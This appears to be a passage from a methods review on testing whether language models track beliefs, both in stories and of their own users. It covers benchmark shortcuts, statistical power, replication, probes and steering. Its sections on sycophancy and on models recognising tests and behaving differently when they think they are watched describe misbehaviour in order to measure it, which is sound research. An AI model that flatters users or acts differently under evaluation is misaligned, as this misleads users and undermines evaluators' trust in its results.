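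In the film world, the same cases take place at a foreign film festival. The character doesn't speak the local language and must choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each film lasts two hours and is an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the box and the late film to the basket.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of a rule-based model of human judgement that picks the option where the character expects something he likes, or otherwise the one that takes less effort or time. Agreement was 87% in the container world and 60% in the film world. GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds correlated at 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.56), while a system using a single causal model should come close to 1.

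The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always said "box" would match the human-like answer in 85% of cases. The fall to 60% is harder to interpret. An earlier version of the paper by Muchovej and colleagues also reports how often GPT-4o agreed with simpler rules. For example, it agreed with "always choose the box" in 74% of cases, so it must have said "box" 180 times. Together, these percentages show where GPT-4o agreed with the human-like model.

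| What should decide the choice | Cases | Agreed, containers | Agreed, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and likes favour the near or early option | 36 | 34 | 25 |
| Beliefs and likes favour the far or late option | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| Only the distance or the wait | 171 | 144 | 85 |
| Total | 243 | 212 | 146 |

GPT-4o was not just answering "box" every time, since it identified 34 of the 36 cases where Jason should cross the room. Its agreement fell by 66 cases in the film world, and 59 of those were cases where beliefs and likes gave the character no reason to prefer either film. In these cases it chose the early film half the time, as a system would if it tracked beliefs and likes but ignored the wait. Where beliefs and likes determined the choice, its agreement fell only from 68 to 61 of 72 cases. Most of the drop is therefore evidence about how GPT-4o treats waiting time, and it also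 lowers the correlation of 0.48.

The two worlds aren't fully equivalent either. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but a viewer who dislikes romance can't skip the romance in an action-romance. Such a viewer might sensibly wait for a pure action film, which would be an error under the human-like model.

Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the question, giving GPT-4o the character's choice and asking what he believed or liked. Its inferences correlated well across the two worlds only for beliefs (0.78), compared with 0.18 for likes and 0.39 when it inferred both at once. These results are harder to explain by waiting time alone, though the character's choice still depends on it.

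### Checking inferences against the model's own predictions

Their last check compares a model's answers with each other, so it needs no human standard. Suppose GPT-4o is told that Jason likes only apples and went to the basket, and it infers that he thought the box held only oranges and the basket held apples. The researchers then look up where GPT-4o predicted someone with those beliefs and preferences would go. If it predicted "basket", the inferred beliefs explain Jason's action by GPT-4o's own standards. If it predicted "box", its two answers contradict each other.

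| What GPT-4o inferred | Reproduced the action, containers | Reproduced the action, films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% |
| Likes | 58% | 83% |
| Both together | 56% | 89% |

A stricter version uses Bayes' rule to calculate how confident each inference should be. Suppose GPT-4o gives "basket" a probability of 0.9 if Jason thinks the box holds only oranges and 0.1 if he thinks it holds apples, and both beliefs are equally likely beforehand. After learning that he chose the basket, it should give the oranges belief a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. GPT-4o's stated inferences did not closely match the calculated ones in either world.

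Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated is too strong for the film world. When GPT-4o inferred beliefs and likes together, random guessing would reproduce the action half the time, because each combination leads to only one of the two options. GPT-4o reproduced the action 16 of 18 times in the film world, but only 10 of 18 times in the container world. It was therefore more consistent in the film world, where it agreed less with the human-like model, which is a good reason to measure consistency and human-likeness separately.

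All of these results come from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested in November 2024 without asking for written reasoning. They expected other models to perform similarly but tested none. Their prompts and code are public, so a laboratory can run the same 243 cases on current models. It would help to state the drawback of waiting explicitly and to replace the mixed-genre films with something the character can divide.

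### Training on one test and trying another

Another way to check whether tests measure the same ability is to train a model on one and see whether it improves on the others. It should if training has made it better at tracking beliefs, but not if it has learned only a heuristic for the first test.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding correct answers on different combinations of three theory-of-mind datasets. Training on one of them, FANToM, raised the model's score on new FANToM questions from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, a dataset not used in any of the training, the trained models scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model.

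The gains didn't even carry over to a new type of question about the same kind of conversation. FANToM's training questions required a yes-or-no judgement about a false belief. When the models had to list the characters who knew a given piece of information, the best trained model scored 46% and the untrained one 43%.

Results on a third dataset, Hi-ToM, offer some evidence of what the model had learned. Its questions nest beliefs up to four levels deep, as in what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks. The model's accuracy fell with depth before training, but rose with depth after training on the first three levels.

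| Levels of belief | Untrained | Trained on levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 94.2% |

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a rule that could produce this pattern. The right answer in Hi-ToM is almost always where the object was when the person named first in the question left. A model using this rule can answer the question about Nathan while ignoring Emma and Jack. The rule gives the right answer for 95% of the dataset and for 99% of the questions at the third and fourth levels.

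They then checked eight datasets by asking a language model to propose such rules and testing each rule on new items. Four datasets had serious shortcuts: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ToMi and ExploreToM. These include all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets, so their study shows that training on flawed tests doesn't transfer, but not whether training on better tests would. The shortcuts also cast doubt on the 27-point gain on ToMi that Sclar and colleagues got by training on ExploreToM, since the model may have learned a shortcut that works on both.

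Training on a cleaner dataset worked somewhat better. Zhong and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on OpenToM, rewarding it for correct answers after written reasoning. Its score rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a dataset of conversations, and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. Training it to answer without written reasoning lowered its ToMATO score to 56.8%.

This is modest evidence of transfer. The larger gain is on ExploreToM, which the researchers consider prone to shortcuts, and the gain on ToMATO is only 2.9 points. Practice in reasoning about stories could also explain both gains. To test this, researchers could train a second copy of the model on equally long stories that involve objects but no mental states, and see whether it improves as much on ToMATO.

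### Why 200 variants of 10 stories are not 200 tests

A large dataset can make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester writes 10 stories and makes 20 variants of each by changing names, objects and rooms. A model gets every variant of eight stories right and every variant of the other two wrong. Its score is 160 out of 200, or 80%, but the tester has learned only that it can handle eight of the ten stories. If three of the stories had been too hard for the model instead of two, its score would have been 70%.

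Real variants usually agree less perfectly than this. Statisticians describe the agreement with a number ρ, which is 0 if variants of one story are no more alike than variants of different stories and 1 if they always give the same result. For *m* variants per story, the number of independent items the set is worth is:

effective items = total items / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With 200 items, 20 variants per story and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / 10.5, or about 19. The table shows how the approximate 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% widens.

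| ρ | Effective items | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 74% to 86% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 71% to 89% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 62% to 98% |

Writing more variants of the same stories barely helps. At ρ = 0.5, making 2,000 variants of the 10 stories raises the effective number of items only from 19 to 20, while 100 stories with two variants each would give an effective number of 133. Asking a model the same question many times has the same limit, because it measures how much the model's answers vary but adds no new stories.

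Variants are still useful for comparing conditions, such as a false-belief story and its true-belief control. The tester should then resample whole stories to calculate the uncertainty, as Desai and colleagues resampled model families. The 243 cases in the container world are also variants, so the interval around the correlation of 0.48 applies only to one pair of worlds. It doesn't measure how well GPT-4o's predictions would agree across another pair.

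### A plan for repeating a study

Infant researchers have learned that a result can depend heavily on one laboratory's materials. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a 2007 study in which infants preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed the climber down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the puppet that pushed. The original researchers replied with further experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

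Mitchell argues that AI research needs more of this back-and-forth, and complains that AI conferences tend to dismiss replications as incremental. The essay builds on work by the developmental psychologist Michael Frank and on principles from animal research by Rane and colleagues. Its advice includes testing rival explanations, varying the materials, separating an ability from a task's other demands, and studying errors.

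A second laboratory that sends the same prompts to the same version of a language model checks the first laboratory's code, but it doesn't draw a new sample as a second infant laboratory would. Even then, the results can disagree. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those of an earlier project, HELM. The rankings correlated at 0.74 on average on ten benchmarks, but at only 0.25 on four that were sensitive to answer format, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects.

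A repetition should therefore change the stories while keeping the claim and the scoring rules fixed. For the budget example, a group of laboratories could proceed as follows:

1. **Agree on the predictions.** Researchers who expect models to succeed and researchers who expect them to fail write the rules together, as in ManyBabies 2. They list the answers that tracking and each heuristic predict, and say which results would count against each side.
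2. **Run a pilot.** They check on separate stories that models can follow the file moves and use the answer format, and that people agree on the right answers.
3. **Register the plan.** They publish the predictions, exclusion rules and analysis before the main test, ideally after a journal has accepted the plan.
4. **Have separate teams write the stories.** Five teams each write 20 stories from the same specification without seeing the others' work. Each story comes in matched versions, including a true-belief control.
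5. **Choose models from several families.** Four models from each of six companies tell the researchers more than 24 from one. The researchers record the exact version, date, settings and instructions, since a company can change the model behind a product's name. They include models with public weights, which anyone can test again later.
6. **Add comparison tasks.** The same models answer questions about the files alone and take a second belief test with a different response format.
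7. **Analyse the errors.** People who don't know which model gave an answer compare each wrong answer with the list of heuristics. They also read a sample of right answers, because a model can reach one by bad reasoning.

Researchers should report the results separately for each team's stories and each model family. If models succeed only on one team's stories, the researchers should look for a cue that this team added by accident, as the 2012 group did with the bounce. If only one family fails, they should check its answer format and instructions before concluding that it can't track beliefs. They can then include the suspected cause in the next round's predictions and test it on new stories.

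## Testing what the model knows about its own user

Most tests of belief tracking ask about a character in a story. The model can take the story's account of what the character saw as true, and nothing the model writes changes what the character believes. With its own user, the model can't be sure what the person has seen, and its replies can change what the person believes.

A model's evidence about its user is mostly what she writes, and people leave things out, misremember, and rarely say what they believe. This also makes the model's answers harder to score, because the tester can't look up what a real user believes.

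The model's reply also changes the user's beliefs. Once an assistant tells a user that her budget has moved, she knows it, and the right reply to her next message changes. A test with a fixed list of answers can't adjust to this. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds such changes into its simulated users. Before each message, a program updates a record of the user's goals, mood and concerns, taking the assistant's last reply into account, and then writes the message from that record.

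When a user is wrong, a model can please her by agreeing. It may then seem to understand her when it has only repeated her words.

### Beliefs the user has just stated

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can confirm a belief that someone has just stated. Their test, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions, each answered with yes, no or undeterminable. They made the questions by filling 13 templates with true and false statements from ten subject areas. In one question, the user says she believes that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis, then asks whether she believes it. A third-person version says that James believes something and asks whether he does. The right answer to both is yes, whether or not the belief is true.

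Models confirmed true beliefs 92.1% of the time. They confirmed false beliefs 80.7% of the time when a third person held them, but only 54.4% when the user did.

The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs and 64.4% of their false ones, while DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs and 14.4% of the false ones. According to Nature Asia's summary (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The gap for third-person beliefs shrank much more, from 15.5% in older models to 1.6% in newer ones. The models named on Suzgun and colleagues' leaderboard, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, so these figures may not describe today's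 assistants.

The user had stated her belief one sentence earlier, so the models didn't have to infer it, but they tended to correct her instead of acknowledging that she held it. One explanation is that they misread the question. Someone who has just stated an opinion has little reason to ask whether she holds it, so a model may assume she wants to know whether it is correct. A question about what James believes sounds more like an ordinary comprehension check. Testing users' true beliefs can't show whether this explanation is right, because the answer is yes whether the model takes the question to be about what the user believes or about whether the belief is correct.

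A model that always answered yes would get all of these confirmation questions right, so the test would be more informative if users also denied believing some things.

| What the user says before asking "Do I believe it?" | Right answer | Answer if the model judges the facts | Answer if it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes something true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She believes something false | Yes | No | Yes |
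| She doesn't believe something true | No | Yes | Yes |
| She doesn't believe something false | No | No | Yes |

A tester could also give the user a reason to ask, such as checking that the assistant has understood her before it drafts a letter. If the errors then disappear, the model probably registered her belief earlier but misread the question.

### Telling agreement from understanding

A flattering model makes the opposite mistake and treats the user's false belief as true. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, and genuine agreement as repeating a true one. In its example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A tester can distinguish flattery from tracking the user's beliefs by asking two questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation.

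| Assistant | What does the user think 18 − 12 is? | What is 18 − 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks her belief and corrects it | 5 | 6 |
| Flatters her | 5 | 5 |
| Reports only the facts | 6 | 6 |

Only the first assistant gives different answers about what she believes and what is true. It can kindly tell her that she has written 5 and that the answer is 6. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls a reply sycophantic only if the user has expressed a view, the reply moves towards it, and the model sacrifices its own judgement to do so. Warmth alone doesn't make a reply sycophantic, but failing to correct the user can. A tester should therefore score whether the assistant corrects the error, not how friendly it sounds.

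An assistant that agrees with a user's wrong answer to a subtraction problem may still be able to solve it. If it answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer and 5 after the user has suggested 5, it is deferring to her. If it answers 5 both times, it is making an arithmetic error. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) notes that two models can have the same sycophancy score for entirely different reasons. The tester also needs to include users who are right, because otherwise an assistant that contradicted everybody would seem to be judging independently.

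### Inferring the belief and solving the problem

In real requests, the user's belief is usually implicit. BASIS, a benchmark by Ruan and colleagues, contains 390 requests that rest on a mistaken belief. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were concentrated stock. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to bind the mixture. GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot that way and suggested another way to prepare it.

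Ruan and colleagues compared plain requests for help with requests that told the model to infer the user's belief and background first. They also asked each model separately what the user believed. Another language model marked the answers against a checklist written for each case, and agreed with human experts on 83% to 87% of a sample. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over four subject areas.

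| Model | Belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution after inferring the belief | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

The belief scores are higher than the solution scores, but the checklists differ, so the gap doesn't show how often a model inferred the belief and then ignored it. (Qwen3.8-27B was also the marker, so it marked its own answers.)

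The experiments that changed the instructions or the information are more convincing. GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions scored 37.5 when it was told to infer the user's belief and background, but 26.0 when it was told only to reason step by step, so thinking about the user helped more than extra reasoning in general. Giving models the user's actual belief generally improved their solutions, and giving them a belief and background from an unrelated case made the solutions worse on average.

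However, every user in BASIS is mistaken, so an assistant that distrusted every request would do well. Instructing the assistant to work out what the user believes may also simply hint that something is wrong with the request. BASIS needs matched cases in which the user is right, such as a programmer whose package really is missing.

A good solution doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the user either. With ten turns of history, GPT-5.6-Sol's solution score rose by 31 points but its belief score by only about 14. The history probably contained clues to the problem itself as well as to what the user thought about it. Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, found the reverse gap when models read conversations between other people. Most models could identify a speaker's mental states but could not use a description of them to predict how the conversation would continue.

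### Conversations that last for months

The histories in BASIS are synthetic and ten turns long. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten real people's conversations with an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend. The 27,218 messages cover up to 120 days per person, and their wording was changed to protect privacy.

In a random sample, only 3.4% of messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When a message did depend on something said earlier, the earlier message was a median of 2,157 messages back. A system that looked only at recent messages would find the one it needed in 95.9% of all cases, but in only 2.2% of cases where that message was from the distant past. A tester who reported only the average would miss this failure almost completely.

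Behnam and colleagues therefore added more cases in which the past mattered. They also added 434 messages that opened a new session and needed nothing from earlier ones. Like a true-belief control, these catch systems that bring up the past too often. The systems they tested barely beat chance at detecting when the past mattered. Models also brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the researchers labelled the same earlier messages "memories", even when nothing from the past was relevant.

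Systems that wrote a description of each person tended to add things the person had never revealed. In one illustration, a companion congratulates a user on a job the user was unsure about.

Two of the ten people sent and received 73% of the messages, so the totals mostly describe those two people. The labels also record what people said, which isn't always what they believed. RealCompanion can show that a system has invented something about a user, but not that it has missed a belief the user never expressed.

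### Stereotypes in place of evidence

Models can also fill gaps in what they know about a user with stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this in 14,000 conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Simulated users introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or social class. They then spent six rounds asking for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character traits. Some of these topics were neutral, and others were stereotypically associated with a particular group.

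When users hadn't stated their group, the models named the stereotyped one in at most 2% of answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?" Indirect questions had a larger effect for some groups and models. After one conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

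Some stereotypes persisted even after the user contradicted them. If a man stated his gender and then asked about stereotypically female interests, Gemma became more likely to treat him as a woman when answering indirect questions. Across all pairings of stated and stereotyped gender, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Llama and OLMo showed no consistent increase, although probes detected the influence of gender stereotypes in all three models' activations.

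These are small models from 2024, but newer studies find related problems. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa can shift a model's recommendations, and that telling the model to ignore demographics sometimes increases stereotyping. Asking a model what it has assumed can still be useful. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), the assumptions models reported were related to how sycophantic they were. But given how rarely stereotypes appear in answers to direct questions, a model's denial is weak evidence that it hasn't made assumptions about the user.

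This is shallow user modelling because the model's response depends on what is typical of a group, even when the individual has provided better evidence. The response can also depend heavily on which cue indicates the group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares names, chat histories and explicit statements about the user. The average answers for a group were similar across cues, but the differences between groups changed with the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that different cues for the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways, with dialect the most distinctive. Some variation is reasonable, since a dialect may also suggest where someone lives. But a test with only one cue can't show how a model treats the group in general.

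Bayes' rule gives the correct update. Suppose a user is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and mentions a hobby that is four times as common among women as among men. The odds that the user is a woman are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The user then says he is a man. If women say this a thousandth as often as men do, the odds fall to 4 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.4%.

Five more hobbies of the same kind would each multiply the odds by four if they were independent. The odds would then be 4,096 to 1,000, and the model would again put the chance that the user is a woman at 80%. But hobbies are correlated. A man who designs clothes is more likely than other men to enjoy sewing, so learning that he sews adds little evidence. A model that treated every hobby as independent evidence could therefore end up contradicting what the user had plainly said.

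Models can also keep using outdated information. Behnam and colleagues describe another benchmark, HorizonBench, in which users' preferences change over time. All 25 models tended to choose the earlier preference. A test of updating should therefore include both new information that ought to change the model's record and new information that shouldn't.

### A file-change test

A tester can leave out traits and vary only what the user has had a chance to learn. Suppose an assistant can read the edit log of a shared budget. At 10:14, a colleague, Omar, raises the travel line from 12,000 to 15,000. In every conversation, the user has already approved 12,000 and explained that Priya will use that figure to book flights. At 10:20, the user describes what she has seen or heard and then writes, "Please send the budget to Priya."

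| What the user says at 10:20 | Figure she has in mind | Expected response | Always mentions the change | Never mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She watched all of Omar's edits from 10:05 to 10:20 | 15,000 | Send it | Wrong | Right |
| She watched all of his edits from 9:50 to 10:05 | 12,000 | Tell her about the change before sending | Right | Wrong |
| She watched from 9:50 to 10:05, and Omar has just told her travel is now 15,000 | 15,000 | Send it | Wrong | Right |
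| She watched from 9:50 to 10:05, and Omar has just told her training is now 15,000 | 12,000 | Tell her about the change before sending | Right | Wrong |

On the first three conversations alone, an assistant that never mentioned the change would score 67% and one that always did would score 33%. Adding the fourth gives both a score of 50%. The fourth conversation also helps detect an assistant that says nothing about the change whenever the user mentions hearing about an edit or the figure 15,000. The first two messages differ only in their times, so the assistant has to compare those times with the log.

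The tester should count the set as passed only if all four responses are right, which would happen one time in 16 if the assistant mentioned the change at random. The tester should also score unnecessary notices and missing ones separately. In an office, an unnecessary notice wastes a few seconds, while a missing one could lead Priya to book the wrong flights. So a company might sensibly prefer an assistant that always mentions the change, even though that behaviour is no evidence of tracking.

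Before the test, people should play the assistant to show which responses they consider right. The tester should also decide what counts as warning the user, because a reply like "Sent, with travel at 15,000" might be a warning or a routine confirmation.

To check other abilities, the tester can replace the final request with a different question in each of two copies of the conversation. One question asks for the current travel figure, and the other asks what the user thinks it is. Asking either question in the original conversation might draw the assistant's attention to the change. Researchers who study infants have no equivalent, because one question can affect how a child answers the next.

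The tester can test updating by continuing the second conversation, in which the user missed the change. The tester inserts the same reply for every assistant, telling the user that travel is now 15,000. The conversation then continues in one of three ways.

| What happens next | Expected response |
|---|---|
| She thanks the assistant and asks it to send the budget to Sam too | Send it, because she now knows about the change |
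| Omar changes travel to 14,000 while she is in a meeting, and she then sends the same message | Tell her about the new change before sending |
| She says that travel is still 12,000 and asks the assistant to send the budget to Sam too | Correct her before sending |

In the first continuation, an assistant that mentions the change every time will repeat itself. In the second, an assistant that stops after one notice will fail to mention the new edit. In the third, a flattering assistant will accept 12,000, while one that tracks her belief can say that she still has the old figure in mind and give her the current one.

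The tester can also run the continuations from the assistant's own first reply. The expected response then depends on what the assistant said. If it never told the user about the change, it should tell her when she asks for the budget to go to Sam.

Passing both parts would be good evidence that the assistant keeps and updates a record of what this user knows. It would not show that the assistant has a general causal model of beliefs and actions, since simple records of what the user saw and heard are enough to pass.

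### Simulated and real users

Testers can easily run the file-change test at scale if another language model plays the user. They then know what the simulated user has seen and heard because they decide it. But a simulated user's mental states may be easier to track than a real user's.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played the same customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more complete information at the start, and expressed less real uncertainty. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people would push back. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Stronger general models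 weren't reliably better simulators. For a tracking test, the most important difference is how much the simulated customers reveal at the start, because a user who explains everything leaves the assistant little to infer.

Results can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the simulated customer. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

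They also gave people 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which they had set by running each task five times with a simulated customer. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had failed all five times, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed three times out of five. Across all levels, the average was 45.2% with people and, by design, 50% with simulated customers, so comparing only the averages would miss much of the disagreement.

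Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be luck. A task that fails five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth, even with the same simulated customer. Luck is less likely to explain the drop on the moderate tasks, since repeated runs should tend to move their success rate towards GPT-4o's overall rate of about 68%. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

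Simulated customers also matched some groups of real people more closely than others. GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between real and simulated success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A tracking test with simulated users could similarly miss a problem that affects one group of real users.

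For the file-change test, real participants could edit a shared budget while the tester controls whether Omar's edit appears on their screens. Just before the final request, participants would privately write down several figures from memory, including the travel figure. The tester would then know what each person believed, even if someone had looked away during the edit. Asking about several figures would avoid drawing attention to the one that had changed.

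### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, Claude called an altered story "a classic false belief task" and gave the familiar answer despite the alteration. In the budget conversation, recognising the test could instead improve the score, because a model that suspected a test might search the log for a trap and warn the user about an edit it would overlook in ordinary work.

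The test should therefore look like an ordinary working day. A log with a single edit looks suspicious, so the tester can place Omar's change among dozens of routine ones. Using real participants also avoids the uniform style of simulated users. The four matched conversations also help somewhat, because detecting the test doesn't reveal which user needs a warning. If a model that detects the test only mentions the change more often, it will also give more unnecessary warnings. But it could also compare the times more carefully than usual, and the matched conversations can't detect that.

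One way to measure the effect is to add a sentence saying that the conversation is part of a test to half of the conversations, just as Behnam and colleagues changed only the label on earlier messages. A higher score with the sentence would suggest that the model is less careful when it thinks a conversation is real. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised the test without the sentence.

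The tester can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Some AI companies report signs of test recognition in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Those results depend on the companies' own tests, so a low rate of recognition there doesn't show that a model will take the budget conversation for a real one.

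Researchers could also compare test results with ordinary use. With users' consent, they could collect logged conversations in which a file changed while the user was away, and check whether the assistant mentioned the change when it mattered. If the assistant warns users much less often in these conversations than in the test, its test score is a poor guide to how it treats real users, whether or not the difference arises because it recognizes the test.

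## Looking for a representation of the user inside the model

An assistant might detect that a user has an outdated figure in mind without mentioning it, so its replies can understate what it has inferred about her. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its activations before it starts to reply.

### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe. Suppose researchers have 1,000 conversations with novice programmers and 1,000 with experts. They run each conversation through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token before the reply. This gives a list of numbers, *h*, for each conversation. The list has 2,880 entries in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers then fit a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that this formula gives values near 1 for experts and near 0 for novices:

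probability of "expert" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. For example, with only two activations, if *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5, the sum in brackets is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The researchers test the probe on conversations it wasn't trained on, and usually repeat the procedure at several layers.

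A probe may score highly on that test just because the activations preserve words that reveal the trait. The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the user than the text does. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reviews three further problems with probing. A flexible probe can learn the task on its own, probes can reach high accuracy even on networks with random weights, and the model may not use the information a probe finds.

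The choice of baseline also matters. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) plots a model's activations for written profiles of readers. The activations form well-separated groups, but the groups reflect the wording of the profiles, not what the readers liked. A probe trained to predict each reader's favourite genre was right 44.9% of the time, which is better than a probe trained on shuffled labels (40.6%) but worse than always guessing "romance" (53%).

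### Probes for four traits

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot from Meta. Labelled conversations with real users are scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with given traits. The probes classified users into four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status. "Reading" probes, which used activations recorded after an added prompt about the user, were right 94% to 98% of the time. "Control" probes, which used activations from the end of the user's message, were right 91% to 96% of the time.

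The researchers used the control probes for steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes, in this case by adding or subtracting a multiple of the probe's weights. In the two-number example, subtracting *w* from *h* lowers the probability of "expert" from 0.88 to 0.38. The probe's output changes by arithmetic alone, so the experiment tests whether the model's reply also changes.

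*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, steered several open models on 120 requests and found the same effects as when the prompt stated the user's trait. As the researchers gradually raised the user's apparent socioeconomic status, the models suggested more expensive items.

The researchers also ran a causal mediation analysis, which divides the path from the user's words to the reply into two steps. First they measured how the user's traits changed the probe's output, and deleted single words to see which ones mattered. Then they edited the activations and measured the change in the reply. If both steps have an effect, the user's traits could be influencing the reply through those activations. However, the edits should be about as large as the differences that real conversations produce, because larger edits may have effects that never occur in normal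 use.

A co-author, Viegas (2024), asked in a talk whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. It might be detecting the model's assumption about the user, or only the mention of an expensive car.

### What the wording gives away

Garg tested the second possibility in October 2026 by training a classifier that didn't use a language model on the same conversations. The classifier used only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, giving rarer ones more weight.

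| Trait | Wording only (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Guessing the commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

No probe was clearly better than the wording classifier. The classifier did about as well with only the simulated users' messages, so the clues were in those messages rather than in the chatbot's replies. Some of the clues were specific to the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender.

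Garg's conclusion is limited because these accuracies neither establish that the chatbot has a user model nor show that it lacks one. The simulated users were supposed to reveal their traits, so a chatbot could have produced these scores with an excellent user model or with none. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

A probe can pass the wording test. Garg also applied the test to probes for whether a statement is true. One published probe, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, was right 97% of the time, while the wording classifier was right 49% of the time. The probe had detected something common to both kinds of statement, whereas the classifier had learned about number words, which didn't help with translations.

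Chen and colleagues trained a gender probe on simulated users, and it correctly identified the gender of 89.5% of real Reddit writers without further training. This is better evidence than the original accuracies on simulated users, because real people weren't writing to reveal their gender to a probe. To interpret the result, we would need to know how accurate the wording classifier is on the same comments after the same training, and the share of men and women in the sample.

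### Whether the steering evidence survives

The steering results don't depend on these accuracies. If pushing the activations in one direction makes a chatbot suggest more expensive items, that direction affects its replies, even if counting words would have been enough to sort the conversations. This answers the objection that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

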